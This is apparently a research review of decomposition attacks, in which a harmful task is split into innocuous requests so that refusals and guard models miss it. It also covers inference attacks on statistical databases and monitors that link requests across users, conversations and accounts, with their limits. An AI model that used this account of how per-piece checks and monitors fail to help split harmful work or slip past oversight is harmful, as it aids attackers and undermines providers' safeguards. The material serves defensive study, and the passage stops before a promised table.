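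Some of the rise from 0% to 68% may therefore come from better planning and have nothing to do with safeguards. The clearest test would be to give the whole tasks to a version of the same agent that never refuses. Kothamasu and colleagues instead used a small Llama model without refusal training, which shows that a weak attacker fails alone but not how GPT-5-mini would perform if it never refused.

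They also chose tasks that divide well. When they ran three of the agents on MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark of 365 tasks that other researchers had adapted from existing tests, success rose from about 30–33% on whole tasks to 45–51% on split ones. An attacker with a particular goal can't choose a different one because it splits easily, so this smaller gain may be closer to what that attacker could expect. But GPT-4o planned every split in advance and never revised it. A person who could see which piece had failed and reword it might succeed more often than the agents did on either benchmark.

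### Whether better models make the attacks more dangerous

A model that gives better answers to ordinary questions also gives better answers to an attacker who splits a harmful task into innocuous ones. Liao and colleagues try to make this precise with their theorem, in which a deployed model's risk R differs by at most √(kΔ/2) from R*, the risk for answers drawn from the patterns in its training data.

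The proof has four steps:

1. For one question, the average divergence between the model's answer and the training patterns is Δ.
2. The attacker asks the k questions in unconnected conversations, so no answer affects another. The divergences simply add up, to kΔ.
3. Combining the answers can't increase this total, because the combiner works only with what it receives.
4. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that if two distributions diverge by D, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most √(D/2). Putting kΔ in place of D gives the bound.

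With five questions and Δ = 0.01, the largest possible gap is √(5 × 0.01 / 2) = √0.025, or about 0.16. If R* is 0.30, the deployed model's risk must lie between 0.14 and 0.46. If R* is 0.10, the risk could be anywhere from 0 to 0.26, so the theorem doesn't establish that there is any risk.

The theorem also does not prove that risk rises as models improve. Suppose R* is 0.30 and a better model has a Δ of 0.001, which reduces the largest gap to 0.05. The theorem would be consistent with the risk rising from 0.20 to 0.28 or falling from 0.40 to 0.33.

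In practice the bound may be too loose to use. With five questions, it reaches 1 when Δ is 0.4, and a probability can't be off by more than 1 anyway. Because Δ covers a whole answer, a Δ of 0.4 is an average divergence of only 0.004 per word in a 100-word answer. Refusal training can also increase this divergence, since it is meant to stop a model from repeating some of what it learned from its data.

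Liao and colleagues therefore tested the idea in two other ways. In one, they took 100 sets of instructions from the how-to website WikiHow and had a model break each into separate facts. They then trained small models of different widths on text that had these facts scattered through it but left out the instructions. The wider models gave the missing instructions a higher probability, which suggests that they were better at combining scattered facts. All the models had only three layers, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is in a modern chatbot.

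The other test used 600 harmful goals, 50 from each of 12 fields. A version of Qwen2.5-14B that doesn't refuse requests turned each goal into five neutral-sounding questions. Eight models answered them, and the same Qwen2.5 model combined each set of answers. Four other models then compared the results in pairs and judged which would help more with the goal. In both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the larger models' answers tended to produce the more useful result.

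The models answered about 90% of the questions without any refusal. GPT-5.2 refused outright 1.8% of the time, but gave a partial refusal 19.2% of the time. In a partial refusal, the model typically rejects the harmful purpose but still explains something a combiner can use, such as how the legitimate version of the activity works. DeepSeek-Chat refused outright most often, at 11.1%, and its answers were less useful to the attacker than those of several smaller models, so how firmly a model refuses can matter more than its size.

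One weakness of the evidence on size is that the judges often disagreed. When they compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, at least three of the four chose the same winner for 485 of the 600 goals, but all four agreed on only 123. Their agreement score (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.07, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their score was no higher than 0.43 for any other pair of models.

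When the judges instead rated each result separately, from 0 to 1, even Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.85, compared with 0.98 for GPT-5.2. They scored text on how specific and convincing it was, and no expert checked whether any of it would work. The combiner may also have supplied some of the content itself, since it was larger than several of the models whose answers it combined. It was told to use only those answers, but Liao and colleagues did not measure what it could have written without them, so the misuse uplift is unknown.

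Some of the questions weren't harmless either. One example from Liao and colleagues still mentions the deception it would help with, so an overseer who saw only that question would have had good reason to refuse it.

### Cases outside the laboratory

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, in a cyber-espionage campaign. According to Kothamasu and colleagues, the attackers broke the operation into phases and subtasks, which they ran over many interactions. Brown and colleagues add that each request seemed plausible when the model evaluated it on its own, and that the attackers carried context between sessions. Anthropic banned the accounts involved but did not specify in its report how the attackers had divided their activity among different identities.

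The campaign shows that people do split harmful work in practice, but it wasn't an experiment, so it can't show how much the splitting contributed. Attackers can also lie about who they are and why they are asking. In the payroll example, someone might claim to be an auditor and ask for the total pay of Ana's department. If the office gives that total to anyone who asks, the lie makes no difference, and the attack works because of the split. If only auditors can get it, the lie is essential, and checking the person's identity would stop the attack at the first request. To separate the effect of the lie from the effect of the split in a real campaign, investigators would need to know whether the model would have done the same pieces without the false story, and whether it would have done the whole job with it.

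Even when a task is clearly split, the user may not have split it to avoid refusals. Brown and colleagues count the applications for remote jobs under false identities as a decomposition attack, but an honest applicant would also ask for help with the cover letter one week and the interview the next, because hiring happens in stages. The applications were fraudulent because of the false identities, which the requests didn't need to mention.

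Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how common such attacks are. Liao and colleagues point out that making one would require access to providers' private usage logs, which they did not have.

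## When approving every piece is enough

Whether approving every piece shows that the whole task is acceptable depends on what happens to the property being checked when someone combines the pieces. For some properties, separate checks can't show this, however accurate they are. This is true whether or not a language model is involved.

A property is preserved under combination if the whole has it whenever all the pieces do. If P is the property and C is the way of combining pieces x₁, …, xₖ, this means:

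if P(x₁), …, P(xₖ) all hold, then P(C(x₁, …, xₖ)) holds.

Approving each piece is enough to keep a project within budget if the limits on the pieces add up to no more than the total. Suppose a school has $5,000 for a trip and allots $2,000 to the bus, $1,800 to meals and $1,200 to tickets. If the teacher in charge of each item stays within its limit, the trip can't cost more than $5,000, and whoever approves the meals doesn't need to know what the bus cost. But someone had to look at the whole budget to set those limits. If the school had only told each teacher not to spend more than $5,000, all three could have obeyed and spent $15,000 in total.

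Secrecy often doesn't work like this. Suppose a company wants to keep a product's launch date secret. One employee mentions that the launch is the day after Priya's birthday, and another mentions that Priya's birthday is 3 May. Neither remark gives away the date, but anyone who hears both can work it out.

Checking each remark separately but more accurately would not help. Suppose an overseer reviews every remark and misses one in twenty of those that give away the date. Reducing that error rate to zero would stop more careless remarks, but the overseer would still approve these two, because neither gives away the date on its own. The only way to keep the secret is to block a remark that the rule allows. Similarly, in the agent tests by Kothamasu and colleagues, wherever a guard model was right to rate a piece harmless, a better model would also rate it harmless.

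### Totals that reveal one person's record

Designers of statistical databases faced this problem decades before today's language models. Such a database should release totals and averages for groups, but nothing about any individual. Yet every total contains some information about the records behind it, and enough totals can reveal a single record, as two of them revealed Ana's salary. Denning and Schlorer call this the inference problem in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*.

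An obvious safeguard is to refuse totals for very small groups. The database must also refuse totals for very large groups, since subtracting one from the total for everybody gives the total for the few people left out. A database of n people might therefore answer only questions about groups of between k and n − k people.

Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, showed how to defeat this rule. In their example, a college database covers 12 people and k is 2, so the database gives totals for groups of 2 to 10. Someone wants to know the salary of Dodd, the only woman who is a computer science professor, and asks for these totals:

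| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Men, plus any female computer science professor | 8 | $119,000 |
| Women, plus any female computer science professor | 5 | $90,000 |

The first two totals cover everybody and add up to $194,000. The last two add up to $209,000 and count Dodd twice and everybody else once, so Dodd earns $15,000. Subtracting the first total from the third would have been quicker here, but the longer method also works when the target is in both groups or the asker doesn't know which group the target is in.

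Denning and colleagues call the group "men" a tracker. It pads a forbidden question with enough other people to make it permissible. Any group of between 2k and n − 2k people will do, and the same tracker works against everyone in the database. They found that almost all databases have a tracker and that it is usually easy to find. They concluded that raising k enough to severely limit group size would make a database useless for statistics and still not protect individual records.

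The size rule checks each question separately. Denning and Schlorer call it a memoryless control because it ignores earlier questions. They describe several others, such as a limit on how many characteristics a question can combine, and note that none of them guarantees that the permitted tables won't expose an individual. Adding random noise to the answers helps, but if the database draws new noise each time, the asker can repeat a question and average out the noise.

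### Components that leak only when connected

Some of the totals in the Dodd example depended on her salary, so each of those answers revealed a little about it. A stricter overseer might approve only components that reveal nothing about the secret, but research on computer security shows that even this rule can fail.

The research concerns systems that handle both secret and public messages. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a condition called non-interference, which requires that removing all the secret inputs leave the public outputs unchanged. For systems that behave unpredictably, a related condition, deducibility security, requires that whatever an outsider sees be consistent with every possible sequence of secret inputs. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examines whether such conditions still hold when systems are joined. *Romulus,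 a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, gives an example in which systems lose deducibility security when joined.

Machine A receives secret messages and also sends its own at unpredictable times. At some point it sends the public signal "stop", then announces whether the total number of secret messages it has received and sent is odd or even. An outsider who hears "odd" learns nothing about what anyone sent to A, because A could have sent any number of messages itself. Machine B works the same way, except that it receives the "stop" signal from elsewhere, and it is just as secure by itself.

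The two machines can be connected so that each one's secret messages go to the other and A's "stop" goes to B. Both machines count every message that passes between them. If nobody else sends anything, the counts are equal and the machines announce the same word. But if they exchange three messages and A also receives one from an outside user, A announces "even" and B announces "odd", and anyone listening knows that somebody sent a secret message. Brackin and colleagues add that it isn't hard to combine slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

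*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) remedies this with a stricter condition called restrictiveness, which is preserved when systems are connected. Roughly, a secret input must not change anything in the system that affects its later public behaviour. Machine B fails this test because one secret message just before "stop" changes the word it announces. A designer who insists on restrictiveness must therefore reject B, even for uses where it would run unconnected and leak nothing.

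*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving* (McLean, 1994) explains why secrecy is harder to guarantee than many other properties. A single run of a system is often enough to show whether that run broke a rule, such as never printing a negative number. But timing one run doesn't reveal the system's average response time over all its possible runs. Secrecy also depends on the other possible runs. If a system can produce any public output whatever the secret input, its outputs reveal nothing about that input. If the system is then restricted so that each public output repeats the secret input just before it, the outputs reveal the secret, even though every remaining run was also possible in the original system. General methods for deducing a whole system's properties from its parts cover properties of single runs, so they don't apply directly to secrecy.

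How the parts are connected also matters. Zakinthinos and Lee proved that non-interference is preserved if information flows only one way, with no feedback, and they gave a method of connecting systems that preserves it even with feedback. Machines A and B do have feedback, since each sends messages to the other. The same problem arises under a secrecy condition that several practical checking tools enforce. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, by Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, shows that two programs can each meet this condition and still form an insecure system when they run side by side.

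### Measuring what an attacker infers

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* applies this reasoning to language models. It contrasts two kinds of attacker. One wants to extract a particular kind of forbidden text, as in a jailbreak, and either gets it or doesn't. The other, an inferential adversary, wants the answer to a forbidden question and partly succeeds whenever a permitted response makes them more confident in the right answer.

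The paper measures that success as impermissible information leakage. If the attacker gave the right answer a probability of p₀ before the attack and p₁ after it, then

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁/p₀).

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. The p₁ at the front gives more weight to attackers who end up close to certain. Rises from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first leaks 2.85 bits and the second 0.03. The leakage is zero if the attacker already knew the answer.

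The paper's experiments used multiple-choice questions that a filter would have flagged if someone had asked them directly. In one case, three subquestions raised the attacking model's confidence in the right answer from 10% to 98.5%, a leakage of about 3.3 bits. A jailbreak aimed at the same question got the target model to write about a project with the opposite, protective purpose. The filters passed that text as safe, yet it raised the attacking model's confidence to 80%, leaking 2.4 bits. On average, the split attacks leaked more than the jailbreaks and set off the filters less often. But measuring leakage requires a known right answer and a way to read off the attacking model's confidence, and both are much easier to get for a multiple-choice question than for an open-ended project.

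A harmless example shows how leakage accumulates. Suppose friends are planning a party for Sam at one of sixteen venues and want to keep the venue secret. Sam asks four friends one practical question each: whether to bring a coat, whether there is parking, whether to eat beforehand, and whether a bus goes there. Each friend answers truthfully, and each answer rules out half of the remaining venues.

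| Answers so far | Venues left | Sam's confidence in the right venue | Leakage about the right venue | Sum over all venues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 6.25% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 1 | 8 | 12.5% | 0.125 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 4 | 25% | 0.5 bits | 2 bits |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 1.5 bits | 3 bits |
| 4 | 1 | 100% | 4 bits | 4 bits |

A friend who considers only the question about the coat would calculate that answering it leaks 0.125 bits. The other three friends would get the same figure for their own answers. These add up to 0.5 bits, but Sam has gained 4 bits and knows where the party is.

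The last column applies the formula to every venue that is still possible and adds up the results. After one answer, that is eight venues at 0.125 bits each. This sum does grow evenly, by 1 bit per answer, and the paper proves a theorem about its average over the answers an attacker might receive. If no single answer can leak more than ε on average, then k answers leak at most

kε + a term for dependence between the answers.

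In Sam's case, ε is 1 and k is 4, so the limit is 4 bits. The extra term is zero because the venue alone determines every answer.

The extra term matters when answers share something besides the secret. Suppose one friend tosses a coin and tells Sam how it landed. Another friend saw the coin, and tells Sam the truth about the parking if the coin landed heads and the opposite if it landed tails. Sam learns nothing about the parking from either remark alone, so ε is zero for both. With both remarks, Sam can work out the truth, and the whole bit of information comes from the extra term. Machines A and B leaked in a similar way, because both counts included the same exchanged messages.

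### Answering at random

To guarantee a limit on leakage, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* proposes a randomised defence. The system gives its real answer with probability t, and otherwise returns something that reveals nothing, such as an empty reply. If the most revealing answer would leak L on average, the system sets

t = ε/L, or 1 if L is already below ε.

Suppose Sam's friends answer only yes-or-no questions, so each answer leaks at most 1 bit on average. To limit the total leak over four questions to 1 bit, they can leak only 0.25 bits per question, so they must answer only one question in four, chosen at random.

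The paper shows that the system's usefulness falls by the same factor, to a quarter of what it was. Other guests, who only want to know whether to bring a coat, also get no answer three times out of four.

The limit also covers only four questions. If Sam keeps asking, he will need sixteen attempts on average to get all four answers. With sixteen questions, the theorem allows 16 × 0.25 = 4 bits to leak, which is the whole secret. Someone therefore has to count Sam's questions, including any he asks through other people. A database that draws new noise for each answer has the same weakness, since repeating the question removes the protection.

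A further theorem shows that other defences can't avoid the loss of usefulness. If a defence keeps leakage below ε, the amount an honest user can learn from an answer is at most the sum of:

- ε;
- how uncertain the honest user's answer would still be to someone who knew the forbidden answer;
- whatever the reply tells an attacker about conclusions that are permitted.

Anyone who knows the venue knows whether to bring a coat, and every venue is a forbidden conclusion, so the last two amounts are zero. A guest who asks about the coat can therefore learn at most ε, whatever defence the friends use. A guest who asks what present Sam would like is much less affected, because knowing the venue doesn't answer that question.

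The paper compares this approach to a change in privacy research. People first tried to protect personal data by deleting names, which failed because others could identify people by combining the remaining details with outside information. Differential privacy adds controlled noise so that no one person's record has much effect on the published result. This works well for statistics, since a total for a million people hardly depends on any one of them. It is harder to apply to dangerous knowledge, because the detail that would help an attacker may be the one an honest user needs.

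A provider would also have to know how much each possible attacker could learn from each possible answer, given what the attacker already believes. This calculation is short for sixteen venues, but a general chatbot has no fixed list of questions or attackers. The paper proves its bounds but does not test the randomised defence on a language model.

### Stricter rules or a record

An overseer can make the rule for each piece so strict that approved pieces are safe in any combination, or keep a record of earlier pieces and check each new one against them.

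Denning and Schlorer describe a strict rule of this kind, called partitioning. The database assigns everyone to a permanent group and gives totals only for whole groups. If Dodd's group also contains two women from other departments, every permitted total includes all three or none. Adding and subtracting totals can't isolate Dodd's salary, even if people compare their answers, and the database doesn't need to record who asked what. A group of two would be too small, because the other member could subtract their own salary from the total to find Dodd's.

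However, the database must also refuse many harmless questions. It can no longer give a total for the computer science department, which includes Dodd but not the other two women. Denning and Schlorer consider this loss of information one of partitioning's greatest drawbacks.

A database that keeps a record of its past answers can answer every new question except those that would expose someone's data. Denning and Schlorer describe a method called the audit expert, by Chin and Ozsoyoglu, which records who was included in each total. Before answering a new question, it checks whether any combination of old and new totals would isolate one person. If it has already given the total for men, it refuses to give the total for men plus Dodd.

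This method has drawbacks. The work for each question grows with the square of the number of people, so Denning and Schlorer thought the method might be practical for small databases. It catches only the exact disclosure of one person's figure and would miss a close estimate. Refusals also depend on the order of the questions. If someone had asked for men plus Dodd first, the database would have answered and then refused the total for men, so an honest researcher may be refused because of a stranger's earlier question. Finding the largest set of totals that is safe to release is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it in general.

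An overseer can combine the two approaches. Denning and Schlorer thought that simple limits on questions and a little noise would be secure enough for many uses, and that keeping a record would reduce the need for tight limits or heavy noise.

The audit expert can be exact because it considers only sums, and a computer can check every way of adding and subtracting them. There is no complete list of the ways facts about chemistry or pieces of code might fit together, so monitors that record requests to a language model have to judge what the pieces could be used for. The record also cannot include what the asker learned elsewhere. If a listener already knows Priya's birthday, the company's record will contain only the remark that the launch is the day after it.

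## What overseers gain by seeing the pieces together

To check a new request against its records, a provider has to find related earlier requests and judge what they could all accomplish together. Researchers have built monitors that do this within one user's history, across separate conversations and across large numbers of accounts. In tests, checking requests together usually caught more split tasks than checking them separately. But this depends on the overseer knowing which requests belong together, and sometimes the records don't contain that information.

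### One user's requests

Brown and colleagues first measured how well a monitor does when it reads one request at a time. They took questions that safety-trained models refuse and questions from an existing dataset that models almost always answer, and split both into pieces. The monitor had to tell which kind of question each piece came from.

The results are reported as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A monitor that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

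Llama Guard 3, an off-the-shelf guard model, had an AUC of 0.60 on the pieces, little better than guessing, and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on a fifth of the examples raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89, but those were examples of the exact attack the monitor would face, which a provider can't count on having.

Brown and colleagues then had the monitor judge users. The simplest version reads up to about 100 of a user's most recent requests. It worked well when around half of them were harmful, but a long run of ordinary requests pushes the harmful ones out of that set. A better version keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, however old they are, and has a language model judge them together.

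For simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests, this joint check raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 when the judge was Llama 3 70B, a general-purpose model. With the smaller Llama Guard, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Seeing the pieces together apparently helps much more if the judge is good at working out what they have in common.

Separate checks still determine which 30 requests go to the judge. Suppose a manager asks the payroll office for the total pay of Ana's department, then asks 200 questions about leave and expenses, then asks for the total without Ana. The judge can compare the two totals only if the first request looked more suspicious than most of the 200 questions. Brown and colleagues found that mixing in many harmless requests still raised false positives considerably for every monitor they tried. They published curves for different mixtures rather than a single false-positive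 rate.

This approach also assumes that the provider can trace all the requests to one user.

### Searching other conversations

A provider can instead search its whole record for questions that might belong with the new one. Liao and colleagues built a system that retrieves a few earlier questions from any conversation, then uses a language model to check whether they and the new question together serve a harmful task.

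Ordinary search tools handle the first step poorly because they look for similar topics. In the robotics project that Liao and colleagues use as a harmless example, a search based on the battery question would mostly find other questions about batteries, not the ones about motors and sensors. So they trained a small search model on pairs of questions from the same whole task, which taught it to match questions that serve one goal even when their subjects differ.

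They tested it on reworded questions from tasks it had not seen in training. Its top ten results included, on average, 64.9% of the other pieces of the same task. The best general-purpose search model found 58.8%, although it was more than 25 times as large.

The table shows how well Llama 3.1 8B then judged the questions. Recall is the share of questions from harmful tasks that it flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were right.

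| Earlier questions supplied | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1, found by search | 49.5% | 92.9% |
| 3, found by search | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 5, found by search | 76.5% | 91.2% |
| 5, taken from the same task | 77.5% | 94.9% |

Retrieving five earlier questions instead of one caught far more of the harmful tasks and hardly reduced precision. With five, the search did nearly as well as a system given the correct grouping of questions in advance. A larger judge, Qwen3-14B, had higher precision but caught only 58.5% of the harmful tasks.

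The monitor's 91% precision depends on how common harmful questions are. In a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless questions, a monitor with the figures for five questions would catch 765 of the harmful ones and wrongly flag about 74 of the harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 7.4%. If only one question in 1,000 were harmful, the same monitor would catch 765 of the 1,000 harmful questions in every million but raise about 74,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 100 would be right.

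Liao and colleagues also hid the pieces among 50,000 questions that real people had asked a chatbot. The top search result still came from the right task 95.7% of the time. That rate fell to 77.2% when the researchers added, for each piece, five similar-looking questions from other tasks. These lookalikes were therefore a bigger problem than the volume of traffic. In the hardest version of the test, which also included competing tasks, the search models ranked a correct match first for 88% to 96% of the harmless pieces but only 51% to 62% of the harmful ones.

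A wrong match can hurt an honest user, because the judge may combine that person's question with a stranger's and see a harmful plan that nobody has. The provider would also have to keep and search many private conversations. Liao and colleagues therefore propose using the system to choose cases for closer review, and do not consider it ready to block people by itself.

### Linking activity across accounts

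Some of the researchers who built the per-user monitor later looked for attacks spread over many accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) point out that Anthropic uncovered the cyber-espionage campaign it disclosed in 2025 by connecting evidence from separate sessions. They wanted a monitor that could do this while an attack was still under way.

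Their monitor works in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score, based only on its own conversation.
2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a list of numbers, so that similar conversations get similar lists.
3. The system adds the conversation to the most similar cluster, which may contain activity from many accounts.
4. If a cluster gathers enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious parts together and decides whether to refuse the request.

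Several mildly suspicious requests can together trigger a review that none would trigger alone. Few requests reach the last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

To test it, the researchers had agents work on practice hacking exercises and treated this work as forbidden. They hid it among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations about programming and using websites. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

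| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate check | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Joint check | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Separate check | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Joint check | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Separate check | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Joint check | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The joint check refused fewer than half as many harmless conversations when catching 85% of campaigns in the heavier traffic. It also caught campaigns up to about 30% sooner.

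But separate checks caught 75% of campaigns in the lighter traffic, so most campaigns must have included at least one request that looked suspicious by itself. The joint check added between 6 and 12 percentage points. A provider would also find the false alarms hard to accept, since a rate of 1.47% means about 400 refusals among 27,200 harmless conversations. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the joint check's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, and they do not claim to have solved the problem.

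The method relies on the pieces of one project resembling each other more than they resemble other requests. That assumption was reasonable in this test because the harmless traffic consisted of general programming and web tasks. It would be less reasonable if many honest users were asking for the same things as the attacker.

### Flagging harm at the right time

Within one conversation, the overseer already knows that the same user sent every request, but must still recognise what the requests add up to before the harm is done. Pramod and colleagues studied this with 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks, each split into three to thirteen requests. A Gemma model played the agent and also simulated the results of its tools. Monitors read the conversations as they unfolded and gave suspicion scores from 1 to 10.

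One of the researchers' measures is recall at a 10% false-positive budget. They make the monitor as sensitive as they can without letting it flag more than 10% of the harmless conversations, then measure the share of the harmful ones it flags. A flag anywhere in the conversation counts, so a monitor could score well even if its flags always came after the harm was done.

They therefore also define a harm window, which starts when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and ends with the action that carries out the full goal. In their 72-message example, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window, because at message 1, for example, the agent has done nothing wrong, and by message 71 it is too late.

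The table gives the results for monitors that also used a Gemma model. The last column shows how often the first flag on a harmful conversation fell inside the window.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Recall | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, read alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| All the requests so far, taken together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's current action, given the full history | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
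| Quotations that a model selects from the history | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Reading the full history cut the share of missed attacks from 21.6% to 4.4%. Yet even the best monitor placed its first flag inside the window only about half the time. That figure is somewhat high because the researchers chose each monitor's alarm threshold using the same conversations they scored it on. Setting thresholds on separate conversations lowered scores on this measure by about 12 percentage points on average.

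Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, which was partly a result of the scoring. The monitor that judged all the requests together often flagged a harmful request from the user one message before the agent agreed to it. That flag earned no credit, though a provider might welcome it. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the scores of the five monitors tested this way by 14 to 27 points. Other early flags were harder to justify. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 and found that they often fell on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. In one case, nothing in the conversation up to that point was harmful.

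They also made copies of the harmful conversations in which the agent refuses instead of taking its first harmful step. On most of the models they tried, monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. A provider might still want to know that the user had asked for something harmful, but as grounds for stopping the agent these flags were false alarms, because the agent had refused.

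#### What the agent's own messages reveal

The score of 0.904 for a monitor that reads only one message probably overstates how well checking each piece separately would work. The agent saw the whole conversation when it wrote each message, so a single message could reveal what the earlier requests were for. For example, a payroll agent that had already supplied the total for Ana's department might answer the next request with "Here is the total without Ana, which puts her salary at 65,000." An overseer could recognise the problem from that sentence alone. If a different worker had handled each request, neither would have had enough information to write it.

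The rise from 0.904 to 0.960 doesn't measure the full difference between separate and joint checks, because even the monitor with the narrowest view in the experiment was reading the work of an agent that had access to the history.

Other features of the test limit how well its results apply to real use. A false-alarm budget of 10% would mean interrupting one harmless conversation in ten. One Gemma model wrote all the agent's messages, and another model decided where each harm window began. When two models labelled the same 40 conversations, they chose exactly the same starting message 67.5% of the time. The attackers also didn't adapt to the monitors.

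#### A joint check in everyday use

Anthropic's filters show that a joint check can raise far fewer false alarms, though over a narrower range. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the counts behind the company's switch from separate filters to a joint classifier. Testers tried to find a jailbreak that would get detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions.

They found 13 such jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against the separate filters and 2 in 226,000 against the joint classifier, less than half the rate. The joint classifier also refused less real traffic, 0.038% compared with 0.073%. But the jailbreak counts are small. At the separate filters' rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four, so finding two could have been luck.

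The final version allowed one such jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. But the attempts were all jailbreaks, and a classifier that reads one conversation at a time can't connect pieces spread across several.

### When the overseer can't tell who receives the answers

When two managers each ask for one of Ana's two totals, they may be comparing answers to work out her salary, or each may just need a total for a budget. The payroll records are the same in both cases.

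Sun and colleagues prove that no monitor that sees only the service's own records can get both cases right. The records are identical, so any rule based on them will treat the two cases alike. Releasing both totals lets the attack succeed in the first case, while refusing one turns away an honest manager in the second. A better language model would not help. Neither would reading draft answers or inspecting the model's internal activity, because those are also the same in both cases.

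In practice, shared accounts, timing and network details often suggest that requests belong together. Sun and colleagues give their theoretical overseer all such clues, along with exact information about what each request can be used for. Their limits on oversight apply to requests that remain unlinked even with this information.

#### The cost of blocking blindly

An overseer that can't identify the attacker can still stop the attack by refusing one of the pieces to everyone. Suppose the attacker needs two totals, one for Ana's department and one for the department without her. Nine honest managers also want the first total, and three want the second. The office has to block only one total, so it chooses the one that fewer honest people need. Refusing all four requests for the total without Ana stops the attack and turns away three honest managers.

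If the office is willing to turn away only one honest manager on average, it can refuse those four requests one time in three and answer them otherwise. The attack then succeeds two times in three. Sun and colleagues show that this is the best any overseer can do under their assumptions:

attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

The two quantities are:

- **B** is the expected number of matched benign requests that the overseer blocks during one campaign, meaning one complete run by the attacker.
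- **D** measures how much honest demand stands in the way. For each harmful task, take the piece with the fewest matched benign requests and note that number. D is the sum of these numbers over all the tasks.

The payroll case has one task, so D is 3. With B = 1, attack success is 1 − 1/3, or two thirds. If there are several tasks, the formula gives the success rate on the task the overseer protects least well.

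The proof is short:

1. The overseer can't tell the attacker's request from c matched benign ones, so on average it blocks them all equally often. To block the attacker's request with probability r, it has to block rc benign requests on average.
2. Losing any one piece ruins the task, so the cheapest approach is to block the piece with the smallest c. Call that smallest number d. Stopping the task with probability r costs at least rd.
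3. Adding this up over all the tasks, protecting every one with probability r costs at least rD. A budget of B therefore allows r to be at most B/D.

The overseer can reach this limit by deciding at random, once at the start of a campaign, whether to block the chosen piece of every task or block nothing. Because this one decision covers all the tasks, the formula also holds for an attacker who tries every task and needs only one to succeed.

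#### Ninety-one tasks

Sun and colleagues worked out the cost for 91 programming tasks with 365 pieces in total. In the simplest version, each piece has one matched benign request. The smallest number for every task is then 1, and D is 91. To stop every attack, the overseer has to block 91 of the 365 matched benign requests, or 24.9%. Smaller budgets buy proportionally less protection:

| Matched benign requests blocked | B | Attack success |
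|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 3.65 | 96.0% |
| 10% | 36.5 | 59.9% |
| 24.9% | 91 | 0% |

The overseer blocks about a quarter of benign requests because each task has about four pieces and the overseer blocks one of them. When the researchers used the 11,393 benign requests they had collected, each piece matched between 10 and 53 requests, and stopping every task meant blocking 17.5% of the benign requests. An overseer who aimed to stop only a quarter of the tasks could choose the ones that required blocking the fewest benign requests, and would block only 2.2%.

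These percentages apply only to requests that match a piece of some attack. If such requests made up 1% of honest traffic, blocking 24.9% of them would block about 0.25% of all honest traffic. That is still five times the 0.05% that Anthropic's current filters block, and all the blocked requests would come from people doing one kind of work.

#### What the formula assumes

The result depends on several conditions:

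- The attacker plans every request in advance and tries each piece once.
- The safeguarded model is the only source of the pieces.
- Neither the wording of a request nor the account behind it helps the overseer tell an attacker from an honest user.
- No piece serves more than one task. If some did, blocking one piece could stop several attacks, and protection would be cheaper.
- The overseer knows which piece of each task has the least honest demand.

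The condition about wording and accounts matters most. Sun and colleagues also considered a service where honest requests for a piece come from the same recognisable group, while the attacker's come from somewhere new. An overseer could then stop every attack by blocking only about 0.8% of the matched benign requests. The researchers simulated many arrangements between these extremes, and in one large set of simulations, attacks typically succeeded about 80% of the time when the overseer blocked 1% of the matched requests. How much an overseer can achieve depends heavily on how honest users behave, which public data doesn't show.

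Retries make the overseer's job harder, because an attacker needs to get each piece through only once. Even in the arrangement that favours the overseer most, attack success at the same 1% limit rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen. The overseer also can't learn from its decisions, since blocking a request doesn't reveal whether it came from an attacker or an honest user.

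### Testing monitors against matched requests

Sun and colleagues then tested eight practical monitors, including versions of several published designs. Each was supposed to block at most 1% of the matched benign requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The table compares the best monitor that stayed within both limits to overseers given information no real service would have. In these tests, attackers tried each piece once.

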